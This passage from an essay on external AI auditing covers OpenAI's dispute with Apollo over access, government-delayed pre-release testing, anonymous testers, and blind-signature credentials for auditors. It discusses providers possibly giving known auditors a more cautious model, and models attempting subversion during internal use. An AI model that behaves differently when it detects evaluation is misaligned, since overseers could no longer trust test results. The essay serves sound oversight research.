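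OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily, but he considered them a retreat from Altman's promise.

### Apollo's complaint

In early December, Apollo said its access was narrower than it had expected. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment to be "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

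Part of the disagreement may come from the announcement's wording. The first stage was to cover "selected" models and checkpoints, which leaves OpenAI free to select very few. Chen's reference to initial access suggests that more could follow, but not what or when.

Apollo had agreed to assess claims about much more than one part of one model's training, including whether models attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo would need records of that use to check this, and even a perfect record of one stage of training wouldn't contain them. Nightingale also concluded that the access was insufficient to assess these claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

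The agreement at least allows Apollo to make the complaint publicly. A report that explains what the assessors couldn't see is more useful than one that implies they saw everything. But OpenAI still decides what the assessors see, and Apollo's main alternative is to leave.

### When a government controls the access

State institutes have more authority than a nonprofit, but they can lose access for political reasons. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI, which normally tests such models before release, reportedly did not receive them in advance. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to wait until American authorities had tested the models.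 A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

The reported request was for a delay, and the institute kept some access. On December 1 it published tests of two other OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But a delay can push testing until after a model's release, when customers are already exposed to any problems the testers find. UK AISI could still buy API access to a released model, like anyone else.

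### Testing as an ordinary customer

Anonymous testers open normal accounts and do not announce the audit. They get the same model, filters, fallbacks and rate limits as customers, and face the same risk of suspension. They can't study unreleased models or training records. Where OpenAI requires a government-issued ID, they have to give their names, although the company may not learn why they want access.

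These testers can check whether a declared auditor is getting special treatment without repeating the whole audit. If the model fails on 1% of questions from the declared account and 2% from ordinary customers, about 2,300 independent questions on each side give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Ten testers could send 230 questions each, which is far less conspicuous than 30,000 from one account. They would need to write their prompts separately, or at least vary them, because Anthropic looks for similar prompts from groups of accounts when it tries to detect distillation. Its ban on using several accounts to avoid detection could also apply if one organisation ran all the accounts.

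A difference between the evaluators' results and the anonymous testers' results would not prove deception, because companies try out changes on some customers before others. The testers would first have to compare ordinary accounts with one another. If the results from those accounts match but the declared account's results differ, the company should explain why.

Embedded evaluators could supply the reference answers that IRIS needs by collecting them directly from the model that the company says it is serving. Anonymous testers could then compare these answers with what the public API returns.

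### Proving approval without giving a name

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and companies each need privacy from the other, and considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. One hardware approach is to put the model and the test questions in a sealed part of a processor that neither side can read, and release only the scores. The company would still know that a test was taking place. An anonymous credential instead hides which tester is asking, while letting the company read the questions and verify that a trusted body has approved the tester.

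Cryptographers have known how to do this since the early 1980s, when David Chaum described blind signatures. In a toy version, the trusted body publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and taking the remainder again, which gives back the original number.

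1. The tester picks 5 as a token and 2 as a random disguise, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the body the remainder, 7.
2. The body checks that the tester is on its list and signs the 7, which gives 28.
3. The tester divides 28 by 2 to remove the disguise. The result, 14, is a valid signature on 5.
4. The tester shows the provider 5 and 14. The provider cubes 14, gets 2,744, and finds a remainder of 5, so the signature is genuine.

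The body has seen only 7 and 28, and the provider only 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match the tester to the token, because a different disguise would link the 7 to almost any other token. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. If each token allows one query, the body can limit a tester to 30,000 queries by signing 30,000 tokens, and the provider keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

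Signing tokens one at a time is clumsy for large audits. In *How to Win the Clone Wars* (2006), Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues describe a single credential that its holder can use up to *n* times in each period. For each use, the holder's software calculates a serial number from a secret in the credential, the date and a counter between 1 and *n*. It also sends the provider a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation was correct without revealing the secret or the counter. The serial numbers look random, so the provider cannot link them. But a holder who exceeds the limit has to reuse a counter value, which produces a serial number the provider has already seen.

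The scheme can also identify anyone who uses a serial number twice. In a simplified version, each use gives the provider the sum *I* + *R* × *k*, where *I* is the holder's identity number, *R* is a number the provider chooses anew each time, and *k* is a secret number that belongs to that serial number. A single sum doesn't reveal *I*, because *k* could be anything, so honest testers stay anonymous without having to trust anyone to protect their names. If somebody uses the same serial number twice, with *R* = 3 giving 62 and *R* = 5 giving 76, the provider can subtract and find that *k* is 7 and *I* is 41.

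Some of this technology is already in wide use. Cloudflare has deployed Privacy Pass, which Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues described in 2018, to let people prove they have passed a bot test without letting websites track them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses blind signatures so that a device's request to Apple's AI servers carries a one-time credential, which shows that the request is valid without revealing whose it is. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a draft internet standard that Yun and Wood published in 2025, describes a credential with a built-in cap on its use. Checking that credential requires the issuer's secret key, so the design suits a company that issues its own credentials better than an independent body that vouches for auditors.

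For audits, such credentials are still only an idea. The access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic all require applicants to identify themselves to the company. With an "approved auditor" credential, the provider would also know that it is being tested. It couldn't single out one critic, but it could give every approved tester a more cautious model.

One solution is for the tester to use an ordinary account and show the credential only if the provider flags the account, as a reason not to suspend it. By then the provider has answered the tester's earlier questions as it would any customer's. Another solution is to give ordinary paying customers the same kind of credential, so that auditors are hidden among them.

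Cryptography cannot fully hide who a tester is. If a body approves 200 testers but only three of them study hiring bias, a provider that sees questions about job applications can guess that they came from one of those three. Internet addresses, working hours and payment details can narrow it down further. But if the provider can't link a tester's queries at all, it can't detect attacks that show up only across many requests. Giving each study its own pseudonym would be a reasonable compromise, since the provider could then link the study's queries without knowing who runs it.

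### Stolen and shared credentials

Anonymity makes stolen credentials harder to deal with. When a university's API key leaks, the provider can see where the traffic comes from and call the university, but with an unlinkable credential it can see only that some approved tester is asking strange questions. The query cap limits the damage. If the body gives 200 testers 30,000 queries each, they can send at most 6 million in total, well below the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic reported. But distillers who obtained just ten of those credentials would have 300,000 queries, about twice what DeepSeek collected.

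Smaller allowances that expire quickly reduce this risk. If each credential allowed 2,500 queries per month, ten stolen ones would yield 25,000 before the next renewal, when the body could refuse to renew any that their owners had reported missing. But the honest auditor with 30,000 questions would need a year, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then. The body could instead approve a larger allowance for a particular study and let it expire after a week.

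Testers who sell or lend their credentials are a harder problem, because they won't report it. The cap gives them some reason not to share, since every query they pass on is one they can't use. Designers can also tie the credential to something the holder would not want to share, such as a key that opens other accounts, or keep it on a physical device. None of this stops a dishonest tester from personally sending a distiller's prompts and handing over the answers. To catch that, the body would need to examine what its testers do, for example by requiring them to keep query logs it can inspect.

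As with the technical safe harbour, how much anonymity testers should have depends on the subject. A cap on queries is probably enough protection when they ask about loan applications, but testers who ask about dangerous viruses should probably have to identify themselves to whoever supervises the testing.
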